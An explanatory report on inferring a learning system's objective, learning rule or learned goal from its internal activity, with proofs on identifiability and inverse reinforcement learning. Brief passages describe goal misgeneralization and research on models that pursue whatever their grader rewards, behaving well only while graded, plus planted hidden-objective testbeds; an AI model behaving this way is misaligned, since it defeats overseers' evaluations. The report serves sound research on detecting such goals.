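# Can the objectives a learning system was trained on be identified from its internal activity?

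## What is to be inferred, and from which measurements

A learning system is one in which experience changes the internal connections and, through them, later behaviour. Animal brains are learning systems, and so are artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots. These networks consist of many simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Engineers train a network by choosing a numerical measure, such as how wrong its answers are, and changing the weights to reduce it. Many neuroscientists suspect that something comparable shapes the brain. The identification problem is to infer, from the finished system and perhaps some records of how it learned, what shaped it and what it now steers towards.

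### The four ingredients of a learning system

*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) defines an artificial network by its data, architecture, objective and learning rule. The data are the images, sounds, texts or game screens the network receives. The architecture determines which units can connect to which, but leaves many parameters adjustable. ResNet-50, a popular design for recognising images, has more than 23 million of them. The objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down. Engineers call it a loss when lower is better and a reward when higher is better. The learning rule is the procedure for changing connection strengths in response to experience.

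The objective is separate from the learning rule, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a network labels a photograph wrongly. The objective scores the mistake but doesn't determine which of the 23 million parameters to change, or by how much. This is the credit assignment problem, and learning rules differ in how they solve it. Backpropagation, by far the most common rule in artificial networks, carries the error backwards from the output through every layer and computes, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. A Hebbian rule is much simpler. It strengthens the connection between two units that are active together, using no information from elsewhere in the network.

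A little mathematics shows how loosely the two are tied. Write L(W) for the loss of a network with weights W, and ΔW for the small change that a learning rule makes. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, give the condition under which the change is an improvement:

∇L(W) · ΔW < 0

Here the gradient, ∇L(W), points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The condition requires only that ΔW point at least partly downhill. Backpropagation computes the gradient, which makes it possible to go straight downhill, but a cruder rule that goes downhill at an angle also lowers the loss. Many learning rules can therefore optimize the same objective, so we cannot identify the rule from the objective alone.

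Objectives differ in the feedback they use. Supervised learning uses examples paired with the correct answer, such as a photograph labeled "cat". Self-supervised learning takes the correct answers from the raw data. For example, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, which the text already contains. Neuroscientists more often speak of unsupervised learning, a wider term for any learning without explicit feedback from outside.

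In reinforcement learning, the learning system is called an agent. It acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, but is not told what the right action would have been. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes with a reward of +1 for reaching a target object and −0.1 for every other move. An agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it takes each action in each state, for example going left nine times out of ten at a certain junction. Its value function gives the total future reward it can expect from each state. If later rewards count as much as early ones, an agent that stands five moves from the object and walks straight to it receives −0.1 for each of the first four moves and +1 for the last, so the value of its starting square is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. For an agent that wanders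 for ten extra moves on the way, the value of the same square is −0.4. Value thus depends on the policy as well as on the reward. Many agents also contain a component that estimates value, so the estimate may leave a trace in their activity even though the reward itself comes from outside.

"The objective" often refers to several objectives. Brown and Young list the usual stages of training a leading language model: self-supervised text prediction, supervised fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Marblestone (2016) hypothesised in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* that the brain optimises many cost functions, which differ between areas and change as the brain develops.

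### Objective, rule and goal

A system's learned goal, which is what it pursues after training, is distinct from both its training objective and its learning rule. Suppose a dog's owner always calls it from the same park bench and gives it a treat when it comes. The training objective is treats for coming when called. The learning rule is the process in the dog's brain that changes synapses, the connections between neurons, in response to a treat, perhaps by strengthening those that were active just before it arrived. The learned goal may be to get to the bench. The owner would have no reason to notice this until they called from the far side of the pond and the dog went to the bench instead.

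Any one of these can vary while the others stay the same. If the owner had called from a different spot each evening, the same treats and the same synaptic process would probably have produced a dog that runs to its owner. A different synaptic process might also have produced the dog that runs to the bench. Evidence about one is therefore weak evidence about another. A signal in this dog's brain that grew stronger as it approached the bench would be a good clue to the learned goal, but a misleading clue to what the owner was rewarding.

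Artificial agents make much the same mistake as the dog. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. They point to the same mismatch in humans, since evolution selects for genetic fitness, yet people tend to care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have.

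The human case is more complicated than the video game because two processes shaped the human brain, evolution and learning within a lifetime. Doerig and colleagues consider it unclear which of these the training of an artificial network resembles. A claim about "the brain's objective" can therefore refer to the objective of either process.

### Four kinds of measurement

Internal activity means the firing of neurons or the activations of artificial units, as distinct from outputs and connection strengths. Researchers most often measure it in a single snapshot, recording the responses of many units to a set of inputs, usually after learning has finished. They can also take several snapshots during learning. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) uses the simplest form of this method, subtracting each neuron's average activity over early trials from its average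 over late trials. The result is a direction of change, which a snapshot of the finished system does not contain. Researchers can compare this direction with the one that each candidate learning rule predicts.

The remaining measurements are connection strengths and behaviour. Behaviour is everything the system visibly does, including its mistakes and its responses to situations unlike those in its training.

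| Measurement | In a brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| One snapshot of activity | A small sample of neurons, with noise | Every unit, exactly |
| Snapshots through learning | Feasible for a task that the animal learns in the laboratory; not for its evolution | Complete, if the developer saved copies during training |
| Connection strengths | A small sample of synapses, with noise | Every weight, exactly |
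| Behaviour | Easy to observe, though trials are limited | As many trials as computing time allows, on any input |

Researchers can measure far less of a brain than of an artificial network. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) compared the several hundred neurons in a typical recording at the time with the hundreds of millions in the visual cortex, a ratio of roughly one in a million. In a simulation, as Bredenberg and Savin note, the researcher has total access to activity, inputs and connection strengths throughout learning. Much of the work on brains therefore begins with artificial networks, because a method that fails with access to every unit and weight has little chance with one neuron in a million.

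In principle, researchers can have complete access to a network, but with a commercial language model, access depends on who is studying it. The company that trained the model can have all four measurements. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, gets the weights and the activity but seldom the copies saved during training, known as checkpoints. A customer who uses a closed model through a website sees only its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints from a single reinforcement-learning run of o3, an OpenAI model. This was possible because the team included OpenAI staff as well as researchers from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

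Any of these measurements becomes more informative when the researcher also intervenes. In an artificial network, researchers can easily silence a group of units and see what changes. Neuroscientists can stimulate large populations of neurons with light (optogenetics), but with much coarser control. Højmark and colleagues instead intervened by training two copies of a model on documents that implied opposite preferences on the part of its grader, the program or person that scores its answers. They then measured how far the behaviour of the two copies diverged.

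### What it means to identify something

Even complete access does not guarantee an answer. Suppose someone wants to find two numbers, a and b, but can measure only their sum, which is 10. The pair could be 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or −2 and 12, and more accurate or repeated measurements would not help, because every such pair produces the same data. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. In this example, the sum is identifiable, but a and b are not.

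A reading of a + b = 10 rules out some pairs, such as 3 and 8, but leaves many others. A quantity is partially identifiable when data narrow the possibilities to a set of candidates that no further data of that kind can tell apart. A different kind of measurement can shrink the set. If a second instrument measures a − b and reads 4, then a = 7 and b = 3. An assumption can also shrink it. If a and b must be positive whole numbers, nine pairs remain (counting 3 and 7 separately from 7 and 3). An assumption narrows the set even if it is false, and much of the disagreement over inferred objectives is about assumptions of this sort.

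How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the answer will be used for. Someone who only needs a + b to pay a bill doesn't need to know which pair of values is right. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this problem for reward functions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are infinite. In practice, this matters only if the differences between them affect what the inferred reward will be used for.

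A brain may not have an objective to find. An artificial network's training objective is a historical fact, because somebody wrote it in code. For a brain, an objective is a way of describing what changes in synapses achieve, and Bredenberg and Savin judge such a description by how much it explains and how simple it is. Without requiring simplicity, the exercise would be empty, because one could always say that a brain's objective is to do exactly what it does. They also note that the Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, fits this approach poorly. In it, a Hebbian rule stores patterns so that a fragment of one recalls the whole. The rule is useful because it creates stable patterns of activity, not because it directly minimises an objective.

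### Why neuroscientists and AI developers ask

Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, sort the field's models by whether they address what happens, how it happens, or why. Calling a neuron a "place cell" because it fires when the animal is in a particular spot answers a "what" question. Answering a "why" question calls for a normative model, which explains a neural system as the best solution to a stated objective under stated constraints, such as noise or limited energy. Researchers have proposed normative models for sensation, movement and memory. According to the introduction to *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, it has remained difficult to test rigorously which of the proposed functions, if any, a real circuit carries out.

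An AI developer, by contrast, chose the training objective and the learning rule and has no need to infer either. The developer does not know what goal the model learned, and good behaviour in training does not reveal it. Højmark and colleagues recall a program that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them. Their main worry is a model that does whatever it predicts its grader will reward. Such a model can behave identically to one with benign goals while it is being graded, so a high score on a safety test does not distinguish the two. If internal activity did distinguish them, developers would have a check that does not depend on how the model behaves when observed.

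The two fields are therefore trying to infer different things, and a success in one does not automatically carry over to the other. This report starts with proofs about when different objectives lead to the same network, and about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the agent pursues it. These proofs set limits that no experiment can overcome. The report then covers methods that assume neurons are optimal and solve for the objective, followed by simulations in which the researcher knows the learning rule, recordings from living brains, and comparisons of those recordings with task-optimised networks, which are artificial networks trained on a known task. Researchers have also tested these comparisons on networks whose training they knew, to see whether the method picks the right answer. The work on language models begins with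 planted-objective models, which researchers deliberately train to have a known hidden aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released one as a testbed for detection methods. The report then discusses reinforcement-learning agents with a known reward but an uncertain goal, and finally audits of released language models, for which there is no known correct answer to check the results against.

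## Proofs that different objectives can produce the same network

Suppose a researcher knows every weight of a trained network, and also knows that training succeeded completely, so that no other weights would give a lower loss. Even this does not identify the loss. Bredenberg and Savin prove it in a few lines. Write W* for the trained weights and L for the loss they minimise:

L(W*) ≤ L(W) for every W

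Now take any strictly increasing function σ, meaning one whose output always goes up when its input goes up. Doubling is an example, and so is taking the exponential. Applying σ to both sides leaves the inequality the same way round:

σ(L(W*)) ≤ σ(L(W)) for every W

So W* also minimises the new loss σ(L), and there are infinitely many choices of σ. For example, a network that minimises its average error also minimises twice that average and the exponential of that average.

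Watching the network learn does not remove this ambiguity. Suppose the researcher can see the weight change ΔW that the learning rule makes from any starting point, and confirms that it always lowers L, so ∇L · ΔW is negative. By the chain rule, the gradient of σ(L) is ∇L multiplied by the slope of σ. As long as that slope is positive, ∇σ(L) · ΔW is also negative, so every update that lowers L also lowers σ(L). Bredenberg and Savin conclude that trained circuits and plasticity rules can "at most partially constrain" the objective.

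On its own, this ambiguity is mild, because L and σ(L) rank all possible networks in the same order. It starts to matter if the loss is only one part of a larger objective. For example, if a brain trades accuracy against energy, squaring the accuracy term changes the best compromise. The proof also applies only to the total loss, not to the error on each example, so it does not make absolute error and squared error equivalent. If one network makes errors of 3 and 3 on two examples, and another makes errors of 0 and 5, the second has the lower average absolute error (2.5 against 3), but the first has the lower average squared error (9 against 12.5).

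The finished weights alone leave a much larger set of candidate objectives, since any function with its lowest point at W* fits them, however it ranks other networks. Bredenberg and Savin describe how one objective can be mistaken for another in neuroscience. Some synaptic changes seem to keep a cell's excitatory and inhibitory inputs in balance. That balance could be an objective in its own right, or a by-product of a circuit learning to predict its sensory input. Sensory systems might also serve to model the world, preserve information about a stimulus or remove noise from it, and these different objectives often lead to similar synaptic changes.

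### Trading the objective against the learning rule

If the learning rule is also unknown, even a complete record of learning can fit objectives that disagree about which networks are good. Two weights are enough to show this. Consider the losses

L₁(w) = (w₁² + w₂²)/2, with gradient (w₁, w₂)

L₂(w) = (w₁² + 4w₂²)/2, with gradient (w₁, 4w₂)

Two systems start at w = (2, 1) with a step size of 0.1. The first uses plain gradient descent on L₁, so it subtracts 0.1 × (2, 1) and arrives at (1.8, 0.9). The second descends on L₂, but its learning rule divides the second component of every step by 4. The gradient of L₂ is (2, 4), which the rule turns into (2, 1), so the second system also arrives at (1.8, 0.9). The two updates match at every point, so if the systems start with the same weights, their weights stay the same throughout training and recordings of the two would be identical. Yet L₁ and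 L₂ are not versions of each other in the way that L and σ(L) are, because they can disagree about which weights are better. The weights (0, 1.5) have a lower loss than (2, 0) under L₁ (1.125 against 2), but a higher loss under L₂ (4.5 against 2).

Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, explain the factor of 4. Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss most for a given step length, so it requires a way of measuring length, called a metric. The rule that divides by 4 is steepest descent on L₂ when the squared length of a step is Δw₁² + 4Δw₂², so that a change in w₂ counts as longer than an equal change in w₁. They compare this to a mountaineer using a sheared map, where a route that crosses the contour lines at right angles on the map does not cross them at right angles on the ground.

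The ground determines the correct distances on a mountain, but there is no such standard for measuring changes in synapses. A synapse can change both the probability that it releases transmitter and the size of the response to each release, and it isn't obvious how large a change in one equals a given change in the other. A metric on n adjustable quantities has n(n + 1)/2 free entries, each of which can vary with the values of those quantities. That makes three entries for two weights and about 260 trillion for the 23 million parameters of ResNet-50.

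An observer can infer much more about the objective if the metric is known. Surace and colleagues show that if the metric is known and some objective fits the observed flow of the weights, the flow determines that objective up to an added constant. In the example above, someone who knew that the system took plain gradient steps of size 0.1 could deduce L₁ and rule out even 2L₁, which would make the steps twice as long. If the metric is unknown, then away from the resting points of learning, the flow is steepest descent under some metric for any smooth objective that keeps falling along it. Resting points are excluded because the required metric may not be valid there. For a single weight that decays according to dx/dt = −x, the objective x⁴ fits if the metric is 4x², but this is zero at x = 0, where a proper metric has to be positive.

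*Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) shows how to take any sufficiently small update that lowers a loss and construct a metric under which the update is steepest descent on that loss. The paper applies this construction to a small network learning to classify handwritten digits by feedback alignment, a learning rule that sends errors backwards through fixed random connections instead of the network's own weights. With a suitable metric, feedback alignment is gradient descent, although it is usually presented as an alternative. Unless the metric is restricted, saying that a brain descends the gradient of some loss therefore adds almost nothing to saying that the loss goes down.

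The recipe also gives a way to compare candidate objectives, because some need a more distorted metric than others. Let ψ be the angle between the observed update and the direction of plain gradient descent. A metric's condition number is the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretching factor, and the smallest condition number that will work is

(1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|)

The distortion needed is 1 when the update goes straight downhill, 3 when it is 30 degrees off, and about 130 when it is 80 degrees off. For L₂ at the point (2, 1), the angle is about 37 degrees and the distortion is exactly 4. A researcher who preferred the objective that needs the least distortion would choose L₁. But that is a preference for simplicity, and evolution did not necessarily select for simplicity.

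Biology might supply a better restriction. Surace and colleagues suggest metrics that reflect how much metabolic energy a change requires, or that treat all neurons of one type alike. They also show that, for one model of how synapses change their release probability and response size, the available measurements fit the ordinary Euclidean metric but were probably too few to rule out one based on metabolic energy.

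### What observed updates rule out

Steepest descent lowers its objective under every metric, so an objective that rises along the path can be ruled out whatever the metric. For example, L₃(w) = (w₁ − 3)² + w₂² is lowest at (3, 0). When the weights move from (2, 1) to (1.8, 0.9), L₃ rises from 2 to 2.25, so the system is not minimising it. Whether a short recording rules out L₃ depends on where the system starts. If it had started at (5, 0) and moved to (4.5, 0), L₃ would have fallen from 4 to 2.25 and would have remained a candidate. Recording learning from many starting points eliminates more candidates than a long recording of one path that soon settles down.

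Some records of the weights during training rule out every fixed objective. If the weights change and later return to exactly their earlier values, any fixed function of the weights also returns to its earlier value, so it cannot have decreased the whole time.

In practice the test has to allow for temporary increases in the loss, because a network that learns from a few examples at a time often gets slightly worse overall on a single step. Shoji and colleagues therefore require only that the loss be lower at the end of a chosen window than at the start. If that holds for every window of that length, the loss averaged over the window falls continuously, even when the loss itself goes up and down. But a longer window excludes fewer objectives, because a researcher can no longer reject an objective for rising briefly.

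### Networks that compute the same function with different activity

Neuroscientists can seldom watch weights change and usually have only recordings of activity. An input's representation is the pattern of activity it produces in an internal layer. One might expect networks that do the same job to have similar representations, and expect to be able to identify the job from them.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies how far this holds in networks simple enough to solve exactly. The simplest has one input, one hidden unit and one output. It multiplies the input by w₁ to get the hidden activity, then multiplies that by w₂ to get the output. If the task is to multiply by 6, then w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2 solve it perfectly, but so do 6 and 1, or 12 and ½. An input of 1 produces a hidden activity of 3, 6 or 12, but the output is always 6. With many hidden units,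 one can rotate and stretch the hidden activity in any invertible way, provided the output weights undo the change. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the output weights cancel them.

Researchers often compare representations by tabulating how similar the hidden responses to each pair of inputs are, so that rotations don't affect the comparison. Braun and colleagues prove that the task determines this table for some solutions but not others.

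| Networks with the lowest training error that also have | Does the training data fix the table of similarities? |
|---|---|
| No further property | No |
| The smallest overall map from input to output | No |
| The smallest hidden activity and output weights | Yes |
| The smallest weights | Yes |

When the data do not determine the table, it can take almost any form. For a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that solved the task perfectly but made the hidden responses to the items, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. In a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits, they arranged the responses to 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label for any training image. As a result, scores that measure how similar two networks' representations are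 can vary even when the networks compute the same function.

Braun and colleagues looked for a reason why real networks don't generally contain patterns like the elephant. They found that coping with noisy weights forces a network's representation to reflect the task, while doing well on new data or coping with noisy inputs does not. If both weights jitter slightly in the network that multiplies by 6, the jitter in w₁ reaches the output multiplied by w₂, and the jitter in w₂ reaches it multiplied by the hidden activity, so the error grows with w₁² + w₂². That sum is 37 for the weights 6 and 1, but only 12 when both weights equal √6, so noise in the weights favours the balanced solution.

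At this point activity carries information about how the network came about, but not specifically about its objective. A representation of the kind that small weights produce may come from an objective that penalized large weights. It may also come from noise in the weights during learning, like the noise in synapses, or from the learning rule, since gradient descent from small initial weights tends to reach such solutions without any penalty. This is the same trade-off between L₁ and L₂, seen in activity.

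### Information that the output ignores

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives the general condition for inferring a property of a network's representation from the network's outputs. It divides the network into a part h, which turns the input into a representation, and a head c, which turns the representation into an output. A fibre is the set of all pairs (h, c) that give the same outputs. A property of the representation is identifiable from the outputs exactly when either every pair in the fibre has it or none does.

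Many interesting properties fail this test because of a simple construction. Add any extra information q(x) to the representation and let the head ignore it:

new representation: (h(x), q(x)); new head: c(h(x))

Adding units that do not feed into the rest of a network leaves its outputs unchanged for every input. The supervised loss is also unchanged, because it depends only on the outputs. The program from the previous section seemed to detect pneumonia but had learned to recognise the hospital. A different network might diagnose pneumonia correctly from the lungs and still have a few units that register the hospital but do not affect its outputs. A probe, a small classifier that reads information out of a network's activity, would identify the hospital from the activity of both networks. Finding information in a network's activity is therefore not evidence that training rewarded the network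 for having it, or even that the network uses it.

This is less of an obstacle for someone who has the weights, because they can see that the extra units have no outgoing connections and can silence them to check that nothing changes. Braun and colleagues also found that after they added idle units to the digit network, perturbing its weights raised the test error faster than in the original. Sevetlidis shows that a property can become identifiable again if only certain kinds of network are considered. For example, if the head never gives two different representations the same output, and the output stays the same when the input is changed in some way, such as by rotation, then the representation must also stay the same.

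### When outputs do fix the representation

For an important family of models, including many language models, a theorem goes the other way. In Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, the family consists of models that give answer y to input x with probability

p(y | x) proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y))

Here f(x) is the activity of the last internal layer, and g(y) is a list of numbers the model has learned for the answer y. In a language model such as GPT-2 or GPT-3, x is the text so far and y is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Many image classifiers have the same form.

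The proof is short. Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every input. For any two answers a and b, the ratio of their probabilities must then be the same in both models. Taking logarithms of the two ratios gives

f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x) · (g′(a) − g′(b))

This is one linear equation connecting the two representations. If the last layer has M units, then M suitable pairs of answers give M equations, which is enough to solve for f(x). The solution is f(x) = A f′(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every input. The two representations are therefore equal up to a linear map, which can rotate, stretch and shear but cannot rearrange points arbitrarily.

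"Suitable" means that the differences between answers must span all M dimensions of the layer. This requires at least M + 1 possible answers. GPT-2 easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer units in its last layer, but a classifier with ten labels and a hundred final units does not. The spanning requirement also excludes Sevetlidis's construction, since units that the head doesn't use make no difference to any answer. The positive theorem doesn't contradict the negative ones, because it applies only to models whose output uses the whole last layer, and it still allows stretching, which can change the table of similarities a great deal.

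Identifiability is harder to prove for earlier layers. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) prove that these layers' representations are nearly the same from one training run to the next, up to rotations, reflections and shifts, if the trained model's outputs are identifiable and its later layers roughly preserve distances. The more the later layers stretch or squeeze distances, the weaker the guarantee. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distance condition is difficult to test, though several popular training techniques push networks towards it.

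These proofs assume that the outputs match exactly, which two separately trained models never quite do. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' outputs can match closely even when their representations are dissimilar. They measure the mismatch in outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In their construction, two models agree on the most likely answer to every input but arrange the clusters of inputs differently in the last layer. Making the vectors g(y) longer pushes almost all the probability onto the top answer in both models. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average correlation between the representations, which would be 1 if a linear map connected them,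 never rose above 0.001. The models still ranked the unlikely answers differently, but the KL divergence gives those answers very little weight.

Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in ordinary training. Two image classifiers with the same design had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The correlation between their representations was 0.55. The KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, which is not small, so this is better evidence that networks with equal performance can have different representations than that networks with nearly identical outputs can. More encouragingly, they also define a distance based on log probabilities that does limit how different the representations can be. On synthetic data, wider networks were closer together by this measure and had more similar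 representations.

The choice of measure matters in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. In a follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) report that a student trained to minimise the KL divergence can match its teacher's predictions while losing concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, preserved these concepts better.

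### Why a representation is not an objective

Under the conditions of Roeder and colleagues' theorem, models with equal outputs have the same last layer up to a linear map, regardless of how they were trained. Even if those conditions hold perfectly, a last layer recovered up to a linear map therefore contains no more information about the objective than the outputs do. The particular linear map might contain more, such as a sign of a penalty on large weights, but the theorem leaves that map undetermined.

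Squared error and log loss, two of the most common training objectives, are minimized by the same probabilities. Suppose the answer "yes" is right 70% of the time for some input, and a model gives "yes" the probability p. Its expected squared error is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², and its expected log loss, the usual objective for language models, is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). Both are lowest at p = 0.7. With unlimited data and a large enough network, perfect training on either objective would give the same probabilities for every input and so, by the theorem, the same last layer up to a linear map.

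A representation can also match something real in the world without being part of the objective. Nelson and colleagues distinguish between statistical identifiability, which means getting the same representation on every training run, and structural identifiability, which means recovering the true factors behind the data. They studied a model trained to fill in missing parts of cell microscopy images. After applying a standard statistical transformation to the model's activity, they could separate real biological differences from differences caused by processing the cells in separate batches. The model had not been trained to make that distinction, but it was present in the images and was presumably useful for filling them in.

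Imperfect training, by contrast, can help to identify an objective. Log loss and squared error have the same best answer but rank other answers differently. If "yes" is right 70% of the time, an answer of 0.45 scores better than 0.94 under log loss, but slightly worse under squared error. When a network is too small to get every probability right, its objective affects which mistakes remain. But to use those mistakes as evidence, a researcher has to know what else limited the network, including its architecture, data and learning rule.

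## Why behaviour underdetermines reward, and what internal access could add

An agent trained by reinforcement learning tends to choose actions that bring reward, so inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from the agent's choices. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its standard form and identified its main difficulty, which they called degeneracy. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for every action is always one of them, because it makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but nothing in the agent's behaviour favours that reward over the others.

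Skalse and colleagues make the difficulty precise with what they call an invariance partition. For any data that depend on the reward, such as the policy of an agent that maximises it, the partition puts two reward functions in the same group exactly when they produce the same data. The data identify which group contains the true reward function, but no analysis can distinguish between functions within that group, since any calculation from the data gives the same result for all of them.

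The same groups determine when the ambiguity is harmless. For example, if all the rewards in each group have the same optimal policies, the data are good enough for training a second agent to behave optimally in the same environment.

### One corridor, two rewards

Suppose a corridor has three squares in a row, A, B and C. From A the agent can only move to B. From B it can move back to A or on to C, which ends the episode. The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering C and 0 for any other move. The discount is 0.9, meaning that each move of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. From B, going straight to C is worth 1, while going back to A first delays the reward by two moves, making it worth 0.81. An optimal agent therefore moves from B to C.

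Potential shaping changes the reward without changing this behaviour. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, with zero for a state that ends the episode. With a discount of γ, the reward for moving from s to s′ becomes

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be 5 at B and 0 elsewhere.

| Move | Original reward | Change | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 | 4.5 |
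| B to C | 1 | 0 − 5 | −4 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 − 5 | −5 |

Under the shaped reward, going straight from B to C is still better than going back to A first, and by the same margin of 0.19. Going straight to C yields −4, while going back to A first yields −5 + 0.9 × 4.5 − 0.81 × 4 = −4.19. The choice is the same even though the shaped reward seems to describe a quite different agent, one that gets a large reward for entering B and a penalty for leaving.

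The margin stays the same because the changes cancel along any path, except for the potential of the starting square. Entering B adds 0.9 × 5, and leaving it one move later subtracts 5, which the discount reduces to 0.9 × 5. The starting square's potential is the same for every path from that square, so shaping lowers the total for every path from B by 5 and doesn't change their order.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping never changes the optimal policy. They also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, could make a different policy optimal in some environment. Engineers use shaping to guide an agent toward a distant reward.

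### What a policy or a Q-function reveals

The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as usual. At B, under the original reward, it is 1 for moving to C and 0.81 for moving to A. An optimal agent's behaviour shows only which of these is larger. If moving back to A gave a reward of 0.1 instead of 0, its Q-value would rise to 0.91 and the agent would still go to C. Any reward below 0.19 for that move would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, so an optimal policy is consistent with many more reward functions than those produced by shaping.

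An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward if it makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward. A softmax (or Boltzmann-rational) policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 10, an agent at B moves to C 87% of the time if going back gives no reward, but only 71% of the time if going back gives a reward of 0.1. An observer with enough trials could tell these rewards apart. But the shaped reward keeps the difference in Q between the two actions at 0.19, so it also gives 87%.

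Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what remains ambiguous about the reward in each case, assuming the observer knows the environment's dynamics, the discount factor and, for a softmax policy, β.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy (all optimal actions) | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Softmax policy | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
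| Q-function | Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |

The ambiguity about outcomes arises only when chance plays a part. Suppose an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either room has the same average as a reward of 2 for red and 0 for blue, so even the Q-function is the same. But if the probability of red later rises to 90%, the averages become 1 and 1.8. A reward inferred from even a perfect record of the Q-function in one environment can therefore fail in another.

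### Watching the agent in several environments

Shaping cancels out only if the agent's discount matches the one in the formula. Suppose the observer could watch an agent with the same reward but a discount of 0.5. Under the original reward, it would still go from B to C. Under the shaped reward, going to C would give a total discounted reward of −4, while pacing between A and B forever would give about −3.67, because each lap counts for a quarter as much as the one before. The agent would therefore keep pacing and never reach C. If it does go to C, the observer can rule out the shaped reward.

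A deadline can have the same effect. With two moves left at B, the original reward still favours C. Under the shaped reward, the agent loses 4 by going to C but only 5 − 0.9 × 4.5 = 0.95 by stepping back to A and returning to B, because time runs out before it has to leave B again.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that two agents' policies together identify their shared reward up to an added constant if the agents' discounts, or the effects of their actions, differ enough. The result covers agents that earn a bonus for acting unpredictably, which gives them a form of softmax policy. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the difference is insufficient if shaping the reward with a different potential in each environment produces the same altered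 reward in both. The two policies then cannot distinguish the altered reward from the original. Cao and colleagues also warn that when the two agents' situations are too alike, small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the reward.

Rearranging the environment can expose the shaping if the reward depends only on the state and the action, as Cao and colleagues assume, but not if it also depends on where the action leads. Suppose someone locks the door from A to B, so that pressing "right" in A does nothing. If the shaped reward gives 4.5 for pressing "right" in A, an agent at B will go back to A and push at the locked door for ever, which exposes the shaping. But if it gives 4.5 for arriving in B, the agent gets nothing for pushing at the door. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem then applies, and no rearrangement of the corridor will expose the shaping while the discount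 stays at 0.9.

The reward of an optimal agent is harder to infer, however many environments the agent is observed in. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the agent's choices show which action has the highest expected value, but not how much higher that value is than the others.

### Mistaken assumptions about the agent

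All these inferences assume that the agent pursues its reward competently, or with mistakes of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy. If the planner is unknown, every reward fits every policy. An agent that walks to C might want to reach C and plan well, or it might equally want to avoid C and plan as badly as possible. It might also have no preferences and walk to C out of habit, or look only one move ahead and be rewarded for exactly the moves it makes.

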